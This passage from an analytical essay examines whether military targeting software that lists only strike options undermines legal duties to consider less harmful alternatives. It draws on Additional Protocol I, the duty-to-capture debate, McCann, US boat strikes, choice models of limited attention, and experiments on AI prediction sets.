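It can also fail for a planned target if the situation has changed. Suppose that two days after the commander approves the strike on the bridge, friendly troops advance faster than expected and now need to cross it. The staff are supposed to check during execution whether striking planned targets still serves the objective. An officer with a list of bombs could choose the most accurate one and still destroy a bridge that the army needs.

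The reply therefore holds only if planners compared alternatives and their reasons still apply. The cell often can't tell either from a list of weapons. Planners may assume that the cell will reconsider the strike, while the cell assumes that planners settled the matter days ago. If both are wrong, nobody has compared the strike with anything else, even though each group divided the work in a reasonable way. Doctrine also lets commanders depart from it when they judge the circumstances exceptional, so a firmer duty to weigh a less harmful alternative would have to come from law.

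## Whether law requires weighing a less harmful alternative

The law of armed conflict requires commanders to weigh less harmful options, but mostly to protect bystanders. An officer may have to hold fire until the van has left a village, to spare the villagers. Whether the officer must also spare the driver when soldiers at a checkpoint could stop the van is much less clear. Lawyers have argued about this since 2009, and many who have published on it think there is no such duty.

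### Four duties toward bystanders

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains several duties that people often lump together as "precautions":

- Verification: whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one.
- Means and methods: they must take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.
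- Cancellation or suspension: they must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Choice of target: if several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must attack the one that is likely to endanger civilians least.

Article 57(3) is about which target to hit, and a good list of strikes helps an officer follow it. Suppose that destroying the van or the lorry would hurt the armed group about equally, but the van is passing a school. An officer who sees both vehicles, each with an estimate of the risk to bystanders, can pick the lorry. Adding a fourth vehicle to the screen could make the rule even easier to follow.

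The duties to verify a target and to suspend an attack affect whether and when to strike. If the officer isn't sure that the van carries weapons, and the drone can stay overhead, the law may require another half hour of watching. The ICRC adds in its 2009 guidance that anyone whose status remains in doubt must be presumed protected from attack. So a screen without an "observe longer" option may omit something the officer is legally required to do. Once the officer is sure about the van, this rule doesn't require following the van for any other reason, such as finding out where it is going.

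The duty on means and methods of attack covers the choice among a missile, shells and a bomb. It also covers timing, so it can require waiting until the truck has left the village. Whether it covers the checkpoint is debatable, because the Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, and a roadblock may not be one. An officer who verified all three vehicles, chose the safest of the nine strikes and watched for civilians until the last second would probably comply with Article 57, even if the officer never thought of the checkpoint.

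### Who is bound

More than 170 states have joined Protocol I, including Britain, France and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. States outside the treaty are bound only by customary law, the rules that come from what states do in the belief that law requires it. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* matches each duty in Article 57 with a customary rule, from Rule 15 to Rule 21. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) thinks the verification duty is probably customary law in civil wars as well as in wars between states. Customary law would matter for the van even if the drone belonged to a treaty member, because the van belongs to an armed group and Protocol I mainly covers wars between states.

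The United States disputes that the rule on choice of target is customary international law. Just Security's *The Defense Department Stands Alone on Target Selection* criticises the first edition of the Pentagon's law of war manual, since updated, for taking this position. In the article's example, attackers can stop a supply convoy by destroying either a road through a city, where the attack would kill at least ten civilians, or a road through empty countryside. Under the manual, they may lawfully choose the city road as long as ten deaths would not be excessive. The manual cited only a 1991 US Army statement in support, whereas the manuals of Australia, Canada, France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom accept the rule.

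The same manual does require commanders to choose a less risky weapon when it offers the same or a greater advantage. Among the nine choices, an American officer would therefore have to pick the safest of the three weapons for whichever vehicle was hit but, oddly, could pick the vehicle that put the most bystanders in danger.

### Whether the driver's life counts

The dispute over capture began with Part IX of the ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take a direct part in fighting. The ICRC wrote that force against people who may lawfully be attacked "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". It relied partly on a maxim of Jean Pictet, a former ICRC vice-president, that one should capture a soldier rather than wound him if possible, and wound him rather than kill him. Several experts who had advised on the guidance objected that this part arrived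 late and unexpectedly. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, and W. Hays Parks, a longtime Pentagon lawyer, withdrew their names from the project, and Parks published a long rebuttal.

In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (Goodman, 2013), Ryan Goodman of New York University defended a limited version of the duty on different legal grounds. In one of his examples, a fighter with a handgun but no food or rope is hiding at the bottom of a well, and the soldiers above are in no hurry. Goodman thinks the law forbids them from simply dropping grenades down the well. Critics have challenged most of his argument's premises.

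In the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states agreed that the only legitimate aim of force in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces. If so, a killing that does nothing to weaken them has no justification. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities* summarises Parks's reply that the law already settles this for whole categories of people, so an attacker may presume that killing a soldier, or anyone taking a direct part in the fighting, is necessary. *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) likewise holds that lethal force against identified enemy fighters is lawful as a first resort.

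Goodman applies this purpose to individual killings through Article 35 of Protocol I, which bans superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering. This may be the weakest premise, because most people read Article 35 as a rule about weapons, such as poisoned bullets. Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013) objects that Henri Meyrowitz, a scholar Goodman quotes in support, was writing about weapons that make a disabled soldier die of wounds after the battle, not about choosing to kill instead of capture. Jens Ohlin, in a commentary excerpted by International Law Reporter (2013), adds that a list of specific prohibitions doesn't establish a general principle.

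Goodman's argument is stronger under Article 41, which forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. That includes people who surrender, people too badly hurt to defend themselves, and anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". At the treaty conference, some states proposed covering only those who had surrendered or were wounded or sick, but the proposal didn't win enough support. The ICRC's commentary on the final text treats a defenceless enemy as out of the fight even if he hasn't laid down his arms. Schmitt comes close to agreeing in *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013), which denies any duty to capture but would extend this protection to fighters whom soldiers have effectively captured already. Schmitt expects that approach to reach the same result as Goodman's in many cases, and the fighter in the well is plausibly one of them.

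Goodman concedes that there is little state practice on the question. Armies often restrain themselves, but the critics describe this as policy rather than law. Goodman answers that the critics haven't produced examples of states claiming a right to kill people they could easily capture. During the ICRC's consultations, no expert claimed that a commander should kill unarmed enemies who clearly could have been captured without undue risk. Both sides seem to want soldiers to behave in much the same way, but they disagree about whether a soldier who behaves otherwise has broken the law.

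Parks's practical objection was that hesitation gets soldiers killed. Even high-velocity rifle rounds often fail to stop a person, so a soldier who tries to use minimum force may not survive. This is persuasive for a soldier in a firefight, but much less so for an officer watching a van from a headquarters 50 kilometres away. Goodman notes that the duty could fall only on commanders and planners. That would answer most of the objection, and the duty would still cover the people who use targeting software.

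### Courts that required more

In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, the Israeli Supreme Court went further than the ICRC. It ruled that the army may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if it can use a less harmful means. Arrest isn't always required, because it may be too dangerous for the soldiers, but the court called it "a possibility which should always be considered". This is probably the clearest judicial statement of a duty to consider an alternative to a strike. However, the ruling binds only Israel, and it doesn't automatically extend to enemy soldiers because the court classed the militants as civilians. The court also thought arrest most practical where the army already controls the area.

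Human rights law, which governs police work in peacetime, is stricter still. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may kill only when that is "absolutely necessary", for instance to protect others from violence. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the killing of three IRA members in Gibraltar. British soldiers shot them believing they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control, but they were unarmed and there was no bomb in the car.

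In McCann and Others v. United Kingdom (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life. The court faulted the planning of the operation rather than the soldiers, who honestly believed what their superiors had told them. It found that the authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border, and had passed on mistaken guesses as if they were certain. By the time the soldiers met the suspects, they had almost no choice but to shoot. When an officer's only options are nine strikes, lawyers could likewise ask whether earlier decisions ruled out less harmful options and whether the officer was given guesses as if they were certain.

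The stricter rule doesn't normally cover the van. *From Protecting Lives to Protecting State* (Regan, 2019) quotes the ICRC's position that wartime rules govern force against fighters, while the law-enforcement rules protect everyone else. The table shows roughly what each view would require of the officer. The first four rows assume that an armed conflict exists and that the driver is taking a direct part in it.

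| View | Must the officer consider the checkpoint? | Must the officer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parks, and Corn and colleagues | No | No |
| Schmitt | No | No, but soldiers who have already surrounded the van may not shoot the driver |
| Goodman | In effect, yes | Only if it would clearly work as well as a strike and wouldn't endanger the soldiers |
| Israeli Supreme Court | Yes, always | Yes, unless it is impractical or too dangerous |
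| *McCann* | Yes, from the planning stage | Yes, unless killing is absolutely necessary |

Stopping a van full of weapons is dangerous, so even Goodman's rule would often leave the officer free to strike. The views differ more on whether the officer must consider the checkpoint at all, which is the step a strike-only list affects.

### American policy on capture

American officials have often preferred capture as a matter of policy. In September 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said the administration had an "unqualified preference" for taking suspects into custody because prisoners can provide intelligence. In May 2013 Obama approved the Presidential Policy Guidance, which allowed officials to approve a lethal strike outside areas of active hostilities only after assessing that capture wasn't feasible and that no other reasonable alternative would deal with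 the threat.

Under that guidance, a proposal to strike was incomplete until somebody had written something about the alternatives, which a strike-only screen does not require. But an option on the form can still be unusable. Goodman cites officials who told journalists that capture had become less attractive after Obama ordered the closure of secret CIA prisons and Guantánamo Bay. "There is nowhere to put them," one explained. An official in that position could truthfully record that capture wasn't feasible, even though the obstacle was a lack of detention space rather than conditions at the target's location.

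President Trump replaced the guidance in 2017 with looser rules that let commanders make more of the decisions. In 2022 President Biden again required presidential approval for most strikes outside active war zones. Press reports in early 2025 described the second Trump administration relaxing Biden's limits and giving commanders more freedom over whom to strike. The reports did not make clear whether anyone must still rule out capture first. The earlier rules mainly applied outside active war zones, so they would have had little effect on a decision to strike a van on a road in the middle of a war.

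### Boats that the Coast Guard could have stopped

Since September 2025 the US military has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. It had destroyed at least 81 vessels by 1 December 2026, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a strike on 30 November killed six people.

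Interception was an established alternative. US Coast Guard crews have boarded suspected smuggling boats for decades, and the service reported seizing a record of about 510,000 pounds of cocaine in the year to September 2025. But boarding puts crews at risk, and most boats get through. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the first strike that the United States had blown up the boat on the president's orders "instead of interdicting it", and argued that seizures hadn't deterred the traffickers.

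The government argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which it has designated as terrorist organisations. It told Congress in October 2025 that the people on the boats were "unlawful combatants". If that is right, the wartime rules apply. In Parks's view, the United States then did not have to consider stopping a boat before destroying it, but in Goodman's view it might have had to, at least where a Coast Guard cutter was nearby and the crew was unarmed.

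Critics reply that smuggling cocaine is a crime, not an armed attack, so there is no armed conflict and the people on board are civilians. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, took this view in October 2025 and said that officers may use lethal force against suspected traffickers only as a last resort, against an imminent threat to life. If the critics are right, the strikes clearly fail the *McCann* test. Turse (2026), in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*, reports that critics called the campaign's first twelve months "a year of murders".

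The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because a cartel's sale of drugs looks very little like the organised fighting that normally counts as armed conflict. But the result depends almost entirely on whether there is a war. Both sides agree that the Coast Guard could have intercepted at least some of the boats, but they disagree about whether that matters legally.

In the first attack, on 2 September 2025, a follow-up strike killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. Even Corn and colleagues, who reject a duty to capture, say the authority to kill ends once a fighter is out of the fight, and the law of war specifically protects the shipwrecked. The White House defended the follow-up strike as lawful.

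Rubio's remark shows that senior officials knew about interception and rejected it. An "intercept" entry on an operator's screen would probably have made no difference, because people far above the operator had already made the choice. The boat strikes are therefore a warning against assuming that a longer option list would always change the decision. The law on capture, where it exists, has to cover alternatives that officials reject as well as ones that nobody thinks of.

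### Permission without obligation

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli legal scholars, worry about lawful strikes. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy forces but never requires them. Armies have usually left many lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they couldn't find or reach them. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that decision support systems remove the limits on finding and reaching targets. Human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, whereas software might produce 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Destruction could then rise far above past levels without any violation of the law.

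The argument depends on how many targets a force can attack, not on people trusting software too much, and Shereshevsky's own experiment with two colleagues found no automation bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air force can attack ten targets a day. If nominations rise from 100 a year to 18,000, the limit becomes aircraft rather than targets, and strikes rise from at most 100 a year to 3,650, about 36-fold. Officers now leave 80% of lawful targets alone, where before they left none. An army could therefore point to the nominations it turned down as proof of restraint while destroying far more than before.

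This adds to the worry about strike-only lists. When analysts found few targets, most lawful targets escaped attack without anyone deciding to spare them. On a board like Maven's, someone has to decide to spare a target, so legal permission to strike starts to work like an instruction, even though nobody has issued one.

Shereshevsky presents all this as theory. He considers it an open question whether a state in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software, or would attack as widely as its staff could manage. Fast targeting could also shorten a war, which might reduce the total destruction. The two scholars explore a stricter proportionality rule for software-assisted strikes as one remedy. The law could presume such a strike illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or could allow it only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges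 that states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and that defenders might respond by hiding more of their forces among civilians.

That remedy would help the villagers more than the driver. A strike on the van on an empty road harms no civilians, so it would pass any threshold, even with a checkpoint half a mile ahead. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) makes a related argument against autonomous weapons, even ones that follow the rules better than people do. In both cases, Shany and Shereshevsky think perfect compliance can leave out something valuable.

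### What "feasible" means when an option is hidden

Most of the duties in Article 57 require only what is feasible. Several states, including Britain, have defined this as what is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. These states judge commanders on the information reasonably available at the time of the decision.

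Suppose the officer has good reason to doubt what the van is carrying. A second drone is available and could check in ten minutes, but the software doesn't show it. The officer strikes, and the van turns out to have been delivering bread. Was it feasible to verify the target with the second drone?

A lawyer defending the officer would argue that the law did not require weighing a less harmful alternative, because the officer didn't know about the drone, had perhaps 72 seconds, and had no reason to suspect that the screen was incomplete. That is a reasonable defence for an individual, especially one facing a criminal charge. But applied to the whole armed force, it would let a state reduce its legal duties by building worse software, because using any resource left off the screen would count as an infeasible precaution.

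Article 57 is better read as covering what the force, including the people who set up the system, could practicably have done. It puts the verification duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can cover more people than the officer at the screen. Wolf argues that precautions are possible well before an operator sees a target, for instance when someone chooses how the software will sort people into targets and non-targets. Wolf is concerned with civilians wrongly labelled as fighters, but the same reasoning could apply to whoever decided which drones the software would display. In *McCann*, the judges excused the soldiers and faulted the planning that had left them without alternatives. That supports this reading of Article 57 only by analogy, because *McCann* is a human rights case.

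Speed raises a similar problem. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that attacks planned with AI can happen at a speed and scale that make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. The law has to allow for a real lack of time, such as when an enemy launcher is about to fire. But a headquarters that sets itself a quota of decisions per hour has created its own lack of time, and it would be strange if that excused it from checking.

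This reading needs a limit, because no software could list every drone, patrol and roadblock in a war zone, and such a list would be too long to use. Connecting each one also takes money and staff time, which count as military considerations. A fair test might be whether a competent staff with the same radios and few minutes, but without the software, would normally have found the second drone. If so, the software has made things worse and the state should be held responsible. Otherwise, the officer has not lost any option they would have used without the software.

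The checkpoint is a harder case than the drone. If nobody doubts what the van carries and no bystanders are near, Article 57 gives the officer no clear reason to look for a checkpoint, and only a contested duty to capture would. Even where a duty applies, the legal test depends on whether people find options they haven't been shown, which is a question about how people choose.

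## Models and tests of choice from a limited set

People rarely compare all their options. Marketing researchers have studied this in shoppers for decades, and economists have since built models that separate what a person wants from what a person notices. These models explain how a strike-only list could lead the officer watching the van to choose a strike when they would have preferred an option not on the list. But in experiments with software that deliberately limits people's options, participants did better on average with fewer options. These results are compatible with the models because the software in the experiments left out options that were probably wrong, while a strike-only list leaves out options that nobody has assessed.

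### Four shampoos out of thirty

Hauser and Wernerfelt showed in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (1990) that shoppers' consideration sets are usually small. The median shopper considered four shampoos, although more than 30 were available at the time. Almost all the average set sizes that Hauser and Wernerfelt collected for other products, such as beer and laxatives, were between two and seven.

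In an earlier analysis, Hauser found that knowing people's consideration sets accounted for 78% of what a model could explain about their brand choices, and their preferences within those sets accounted for the other 22%. The 78% probably overstates the role of attention, because shoppers also drop brands they dislike, and the analysis counts the effect of that dislike as part of the consideration set's share.

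Hauser and Wernerfelt argue that small sets can be rational. Thinking about another option takes effort, so a sensible shopper adds it only if having it available is worth more than the effort. In symbols, if u stands for the value of each option and d for the cost of considering one more, the shopper adds option n + 1 when

E[max(u₁, …, uₙ₊₁)] − E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] > d

The left side is the expected gain from picking the best of n + 1 options instead of the best of n. An option can pass this test even if it is usually worse than the others. Their example is retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin. Few people want it with most meals, but it may be the best choice when the guests and the food are Greek.

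The checkpoint is like retsina. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best of the nine strikes is always worth 10 points. Stopping the van at the checkpoint is worth 14 points one time in five, when enough soldiers are there, and 2 points otherwise. Its average value is only 4.4 points, so it looks much worse than a strike. But an officer who calls to find out whether enough soldiers are there can use the checkpoint when they are and strike when they aren't, which averages 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.8 points. The call is therefore worthwhile if the time and effort it takes amount to less than the 0.8-point gain.

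In this calculation, targeting software cuts the points an officer loses by considering a strike almost to zero, but the officer still loses as many points as before by making the call. If the call takes away 1 point, a perfectly rational officer will never make it. Better training or a stronger conscience might not help much, since the officer is already weighing these losses correctly.

Hauser and Wernerfelt also separate the effort of investigating a brand for the first time from the smaller effort of thinking about it at each later purchase. An officer with 72 seconds has to do all the work of investigating the checkpoint for one van. A headquarters that connected its checkpoints to the software could do that work once for thousands of vehicles, so the connection might be worth making for the headquarters even if it never is for any single officer.

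### Two officers with the same record

Cost isn't the only reason that people overlook options. Sometimes an option just doesn't come to mind. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model this with a fixed ranking of the options and, for each option, a probability that the person notices it. The person then picks the best option noticed:

chance of choosing an option = chance of noticing it × chance of noticing nothing better

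Suppose an officer ranks waiting first, strike A second and strike B third. The screen lists only the strikes, so the officer notices strike A 90% of the time and strike B 80% of the time, but thinks of waiting 10% of the time.

- The officer waits 10% of the time, whenever waiting comes to mind.
- The officer chooses strike A 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, by noticing A and not thinking of waiting.
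- The officer chooses strike B 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 7.2% of the time, by noticing B and neither of the better options.
- The officer notices nothing 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.8% of the time, and the van drives on although nobody decided to let it go.

This officer would always rather wait, but strikes 88.2% of the time. Suppose designers add waiting to the screen, and the officer then notices it 90% of the time. The officer now waits 90% of the time, chooses A 9% of the time and B 0.8%. Strikes fall from 88.2% to 9.8% of decisions, even though the officer's preference hasn't changed.

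A reviewer who saw only the original record might conclude that this officer thinks waiting is usually a bad idea, and for a different officer that could be true. Imagine a second officer who prefers strike A to waiting and waiting to strike B. This officer notices A 81% of the time, waiting about 53% of the time and B 80% of the time. Those numbers produce exactly the same record as the first officer's, but the two officers respond very differently when something changes:

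| | Waiting | Strike A | Strike B | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer, original screen | 10% | 81% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Second officer, original screen | 10% | 81% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| First officer, notices waiting 90% of the time | 90% | 9% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Second officer, notices waiting 90% of the time | 17.1% | 81% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| First officer, strike A unavailable | 10% | – | 72% | 18% |
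| Second officer, strike A unavailable | 53% | – | 38% | 9% |

Adding an option to wait to the screen nearly ends the first officer's strikes but reduces the second officer's only from 88.2% to 82.5%. Premise C, the claim that decision-makers would have chosen some of the missing options, is true of the first officer and mostly false of the second, but an analyst can't distinguish the two officers by their records.

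Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices from different lists can reveal both a person's ranking of the options and the probability of noticing each one. In their model, removing an option makes people more likely to choose the options they rank below it but doesn't affect the ones they rank above it. In the last two rows, strike A is unavailable, perhaps because the artillery has run out of shells. The first officer still waits 10% of the time, because he ranks waiting above A. The second officer ranks it below A, and his rate rises to 53%. An experimenter could run this test with mock screens. A headquarters could also compare days when its favourite weapon was unavailable with other days, although the two sets of days might differ in other ways.

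The jump from 10% to 90% is an assumption, and a real button might have a much smaller effect. Some evidence suggests that attention is easy to shift. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, found that telling people about the value of a desirable feature greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value. But that experiment tested attention to an option's features, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people notice a whole option.

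The model also assumes that noticing one option doesn't affect the chance of noticing another. If so, the first officer would still wait 10% of the time after seven bad strikes were added to the screen, and a list of nine would do no more harm than a list of two. This seems unlikely for an officer with 72 seconds, who would have less time to think of waiting after reading nine strikes than after reading two. Other economists have modelled shoppers who overlook a product on a crowded shelf but notice it on an emptier one. If officers are like those shoppers, a longer list of strikes makes them more likely to overlook waiting.

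### What a choice reveals

Economists usually infer that people prefer the option they pick to the others available. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows how this inference can fail when people haven't noticed every option. For example, someone who looks only at the first page of search results may choose the best item there and miss a better one on the second.

Their supermarket example is closer to a targeting screen because the shop controls what the customer sees. Two products come in boxes too big to share an aisle. The shop puts the first in the front aisle whenever it is in stock, which sends the second to the back. A customer who visits only the front aisle never buys the second product while the first is in stock, and buys the first when only those two are in stock. A standard test would indicate that the customer prefers the first product, but in the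 example the customer prefers the second.

Masatlioglu and colleagues can sometimes recover the true preference with a weaker assumption than Manzini and Mariotti's. They assume only that if an option the person hadn't noticed disappears, the person still considers the same options. So if removing an unchosen option changes the choice, the person must have noticed that option and preferred the original choice to it. Suppose an officer picks a missile strike on the van, but switches to bombing the pickup truck when the lorry turns off the road and can no longer be struck. Under this assumption, the officer had considered striking the lorry and preferred the missile strike on the van.

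Several explanations may fit the same choices. Suppose someone picks x from a list of x, y and z, but from lists of two they pick x over y, y over z, and z over x. They could like z best and have overlooked it twice, on the full list and on the list of y and z. Or they could like x best and have overlooked it once, on the list of x and z. Under both explanations they prefer x to y, so that conclusion is safe, but their choices don't show whether x or z is their favourite.

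Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that if a person's choices never reverse, nobody can tell whether the person considered every option or noticed only the one they picked. An officer who strikes every nominated vehicle might have weighed and rejected the alternatives each time, or might never have thought of one. Researchers can't tell which is more common from the record of more than 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran. They also can't use the removal test on waiting if the screens never listed it, because the test requires removing a listed option.

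### When people do better with fewer options

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems have studied software that limits people's options to improve their accuracy. Their work is the best experimental evidence that a restricted list can help the person using it.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked 2,751 people to identify what was in deliberately distorted photographs. The study used 1,200 photographs and 16 possible labels, including bear, dog, truck and oven. People got 76% right on their own, compared with 84.8% for a computer-vision classifier. The researchers used the classifier to build a prediction set, a shortened list of labels that probably included the right one, and showed people this list instead of the classifier's best guess.

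One group had to choose from the prediction set. Another group saw the same set plus an option marked "Other", which let them pick any of the remaining labels and so correct the software when it left out the right answer. Even so, the group that had to stay within the set was more accurate at every competitive setting of the software. The study collected 194,407 answers in total.

The researchers explain the freer group's lower accuracy by comparing two counts from that group. People chose the right answer when the software had left it out of the set less often than they chose a wrong answer when the right one was in the set. This is suggestive, but some of those errors came from people who chose a wrong label from the set, which people in the stricter group could also do. The direct comparison between the two groups is better evidence that the freedom to choose outside the set reduced accuracy.

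When the list contained the right label, people were also more likely to pick it from a shorter list, except on the easiest photographs. This makes sense, because someone unsure whether a blurry animal is a dog, a cat or a bear has an easier choice once the software has correctly ruled out the cat.

This result may not justify removing every distraction, including the "none of these" button, from an officer's screen. The participants were paid online volunteers with no special knowledge of the photographs, whereas an officer may have information that the software lacks, such as how many soldiers are at the checkpoint. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) stresses this difference. Good statistical predictions are hard to improve on when the person has no information beyond what the model has, but when the person does have extra information, trusting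 the model over it can make the decision worse.

### What the guarantee covers

Prediction sets come with a statistical guarantee, which sounds as though it might answer the worry about missing options. Designers choose a coverage level, say 90%, and the method ensures that the set contains the right label at least that often on average. The method is called conformal prediction. With the 120 photographs that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez set aside for calibration, it would work like this for 90% coverage:

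1. The classifier gives every label a score between 0 and 1 for each of the 120 photographs, whose correct labels the designers already know.
2. For each photograph, the designers subtract the correct label's score from 1. A high result means that the correct label surprised the classifier.
3. They sort the 120 results from lowest to highest and use the 109th as a cutoff.
4. For a new photograph, the set includes every label whose result is at or below the cutoff.

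If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 120, the result for its correct label is equally likely to land in any of 121 positions in the sorted list. The chance that it lands in the first 109 is 109/121, or just over 90%. This guarantee holds however good or bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier needs longer lists to meet it.

The guarantee is an average over many cases, and Hullman and colleagues warn that people often mistake it for a guarantee about the case in front of them. Software could include the right label for 99% of vehicles on open roads and 60% of vehicles in villages and still reach 90% overall. The calculation also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, which could stop being true within a week if an armed group started moving weapons in bread vans.

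The guarantee covers only labels on the designers' original list, which is the more important limit for the concern about strike-only lists. Nobody in the photograph study could receive a prediction set containing "giraffe", because giraffe wasn't one of the 16 labels. The coverage level measures how often the software keeps the right label when it shortens that list, but it doesn't measure whether the original list was complete.

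A further problem is that waiting is an action, like striking, while labels such as "truck" and "carrying weapons" describe the world. Software could give an officer a set of labels that contains the van's true cargo 99% of the time, and the officer would still have to decide whether to strike, watch or send soldiers. Hullman and colleagues use one list for possible states of the world and another for possible actions. The actions can include gathering more information, with a penalty attached, but only if someone adds it. A coverage guarantee applies only to the list of states, so it can't ensure that waiting is on the list of actions.

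A designer could try to build prediction sets from actions, including waiting. Calibrating them would require past cases with a known best action, which is hard to establish when nobody saw what the alternatives would have led to.

The prediction set that makes an expert most accurate sometimes leaves out the most likely answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three labels that have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The hypothetical expert often confuses the first label with the other two, but never confuses the second with the third. The expert is right 49% of the time when shown all three labels, but 60% of the time when shown only the second and third, because one of those two is correct in 60% of cases and the expert can always tell which.

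This is sensible if the goal is to label as many photographs correctly as possible. But suppose the first label is "civilian vehicle" and the others are two kinds of military vehicle. The most accurate set would then prevent the expert from labeling any vehicle civilian, even though 40% of them are. A list designed for average accuracy can therefore be the wrong one when only some errors kill people. De Toni and colleagues did not propose using their method this way.

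### Right alone, wrong with help

A person restricted to a prediction set will sometimes get a case wrong that they would have got right unaided. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. In an invented example, someone gets 76 out of 100 photographs right alone and 85 right with the software. The software might have corrected 12 errors and caused 3 new ones, in which case accuracy rose by 9 percentage points but the counterfactual harm was 3%.

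The researchers measured this with the answers from the 2023 study and 32,431 more from 145 people working alone. They found some harm whenever the software shortened the list, and a trade-off between harm and accuracy. Limiting harm to 1% of cases ruled out the most accurate settings. A designer who wants the highest average accuracy therefore has to accept that the software will cause some errors that people would not have made alone.

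Researchers can estimate the harm before anyone uses the software. People label the photographs without it, and the researchers count how often someone gives a right answer that the software would have left out. This count equals the harm if a person who picks the right label from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that includes it. The assumption is plausible, but nobody can verify it, because a person can't label the same photograph for the first time with two different lists. Straitouri and colleagues also tried a weaker assumption that researchers can test in experiments, but it often gave only a wide range for the harm.

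A military could adapt the first part of this method with little effort by describing the van to experienced officers without showing them any options, asking what they would do, and counting how many answers are missing from the software's list. If 2% of officers named the checkpoint or another non-strike alternative, the list would be omitting very little that officers wanted, but if 40% did, it would be omitting a lot. This wouldn't show whether those officers were right, since the van case, unlike the photographs, has no answer key. Testing whether officers forget the checkpoint after seeing nine strike options would require a second group who saw the list first.

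The order in which people form their own opinion and consult the set may matter a good deal. Hullman and colleagues describe another image-labelling study in which some people formed an opinion and then checked it against the set, while others used the set from the start to limit what they considered. An officer who thinks of the checkpoint before looking at the screen will notice that it is missing, but one who starts from the nine strikes may not.

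### Fighting a fire one tile at a time

Labelling a photograph is a single judgement with a correct answer, but an officer following a van makes a series of choices, each of which changes what happens next. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested restricted lists in a task closer to the officer's, a wildfire game in which 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds.

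The game shows a forest as a 10-by-10 grid of tiles, some of them burning. At each step, the player picks one burning tile to put out, and then the fire spreads partly at random to neighbouring healthy tiles. A burning tile that the player doesn't put out burns out after three steps. The round ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left. The researchers doubled the pay of the top 10% of players to give people a reason to try.

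An AI agent trained on the game scored every burning tile. The software let the player pick only tiles with scores close to the best one, and showed the others faded. The researchers varied how close a tile's score had to be. At one extreme the player could pick almost nothing but the top-scoring tile, and at the other, any burning tile.

Players did best with a fairly narrow set of choices. At the best setting, they did 29.65% better than people who could pick any burning tile, which means they lost roughly 30% fewer tiles to the fire. They also did 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone. Most of the gain over unaided players therefore came from the AI ruling out bad moves, although the players' own judgement added something.

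The game is closer to the nine-choice example than the photographs are, because the AI restricts actions instead of labels. But every action puts out a burning tile, and the description of the game includes no move for doing nothing. Players would lose little without that move, since putting out a fire uses up nothing they might need later and does no damage to the healthy forest. A strike, by contrast, uses a weapon, may hurt bystanders and kills someone who could have been captured.

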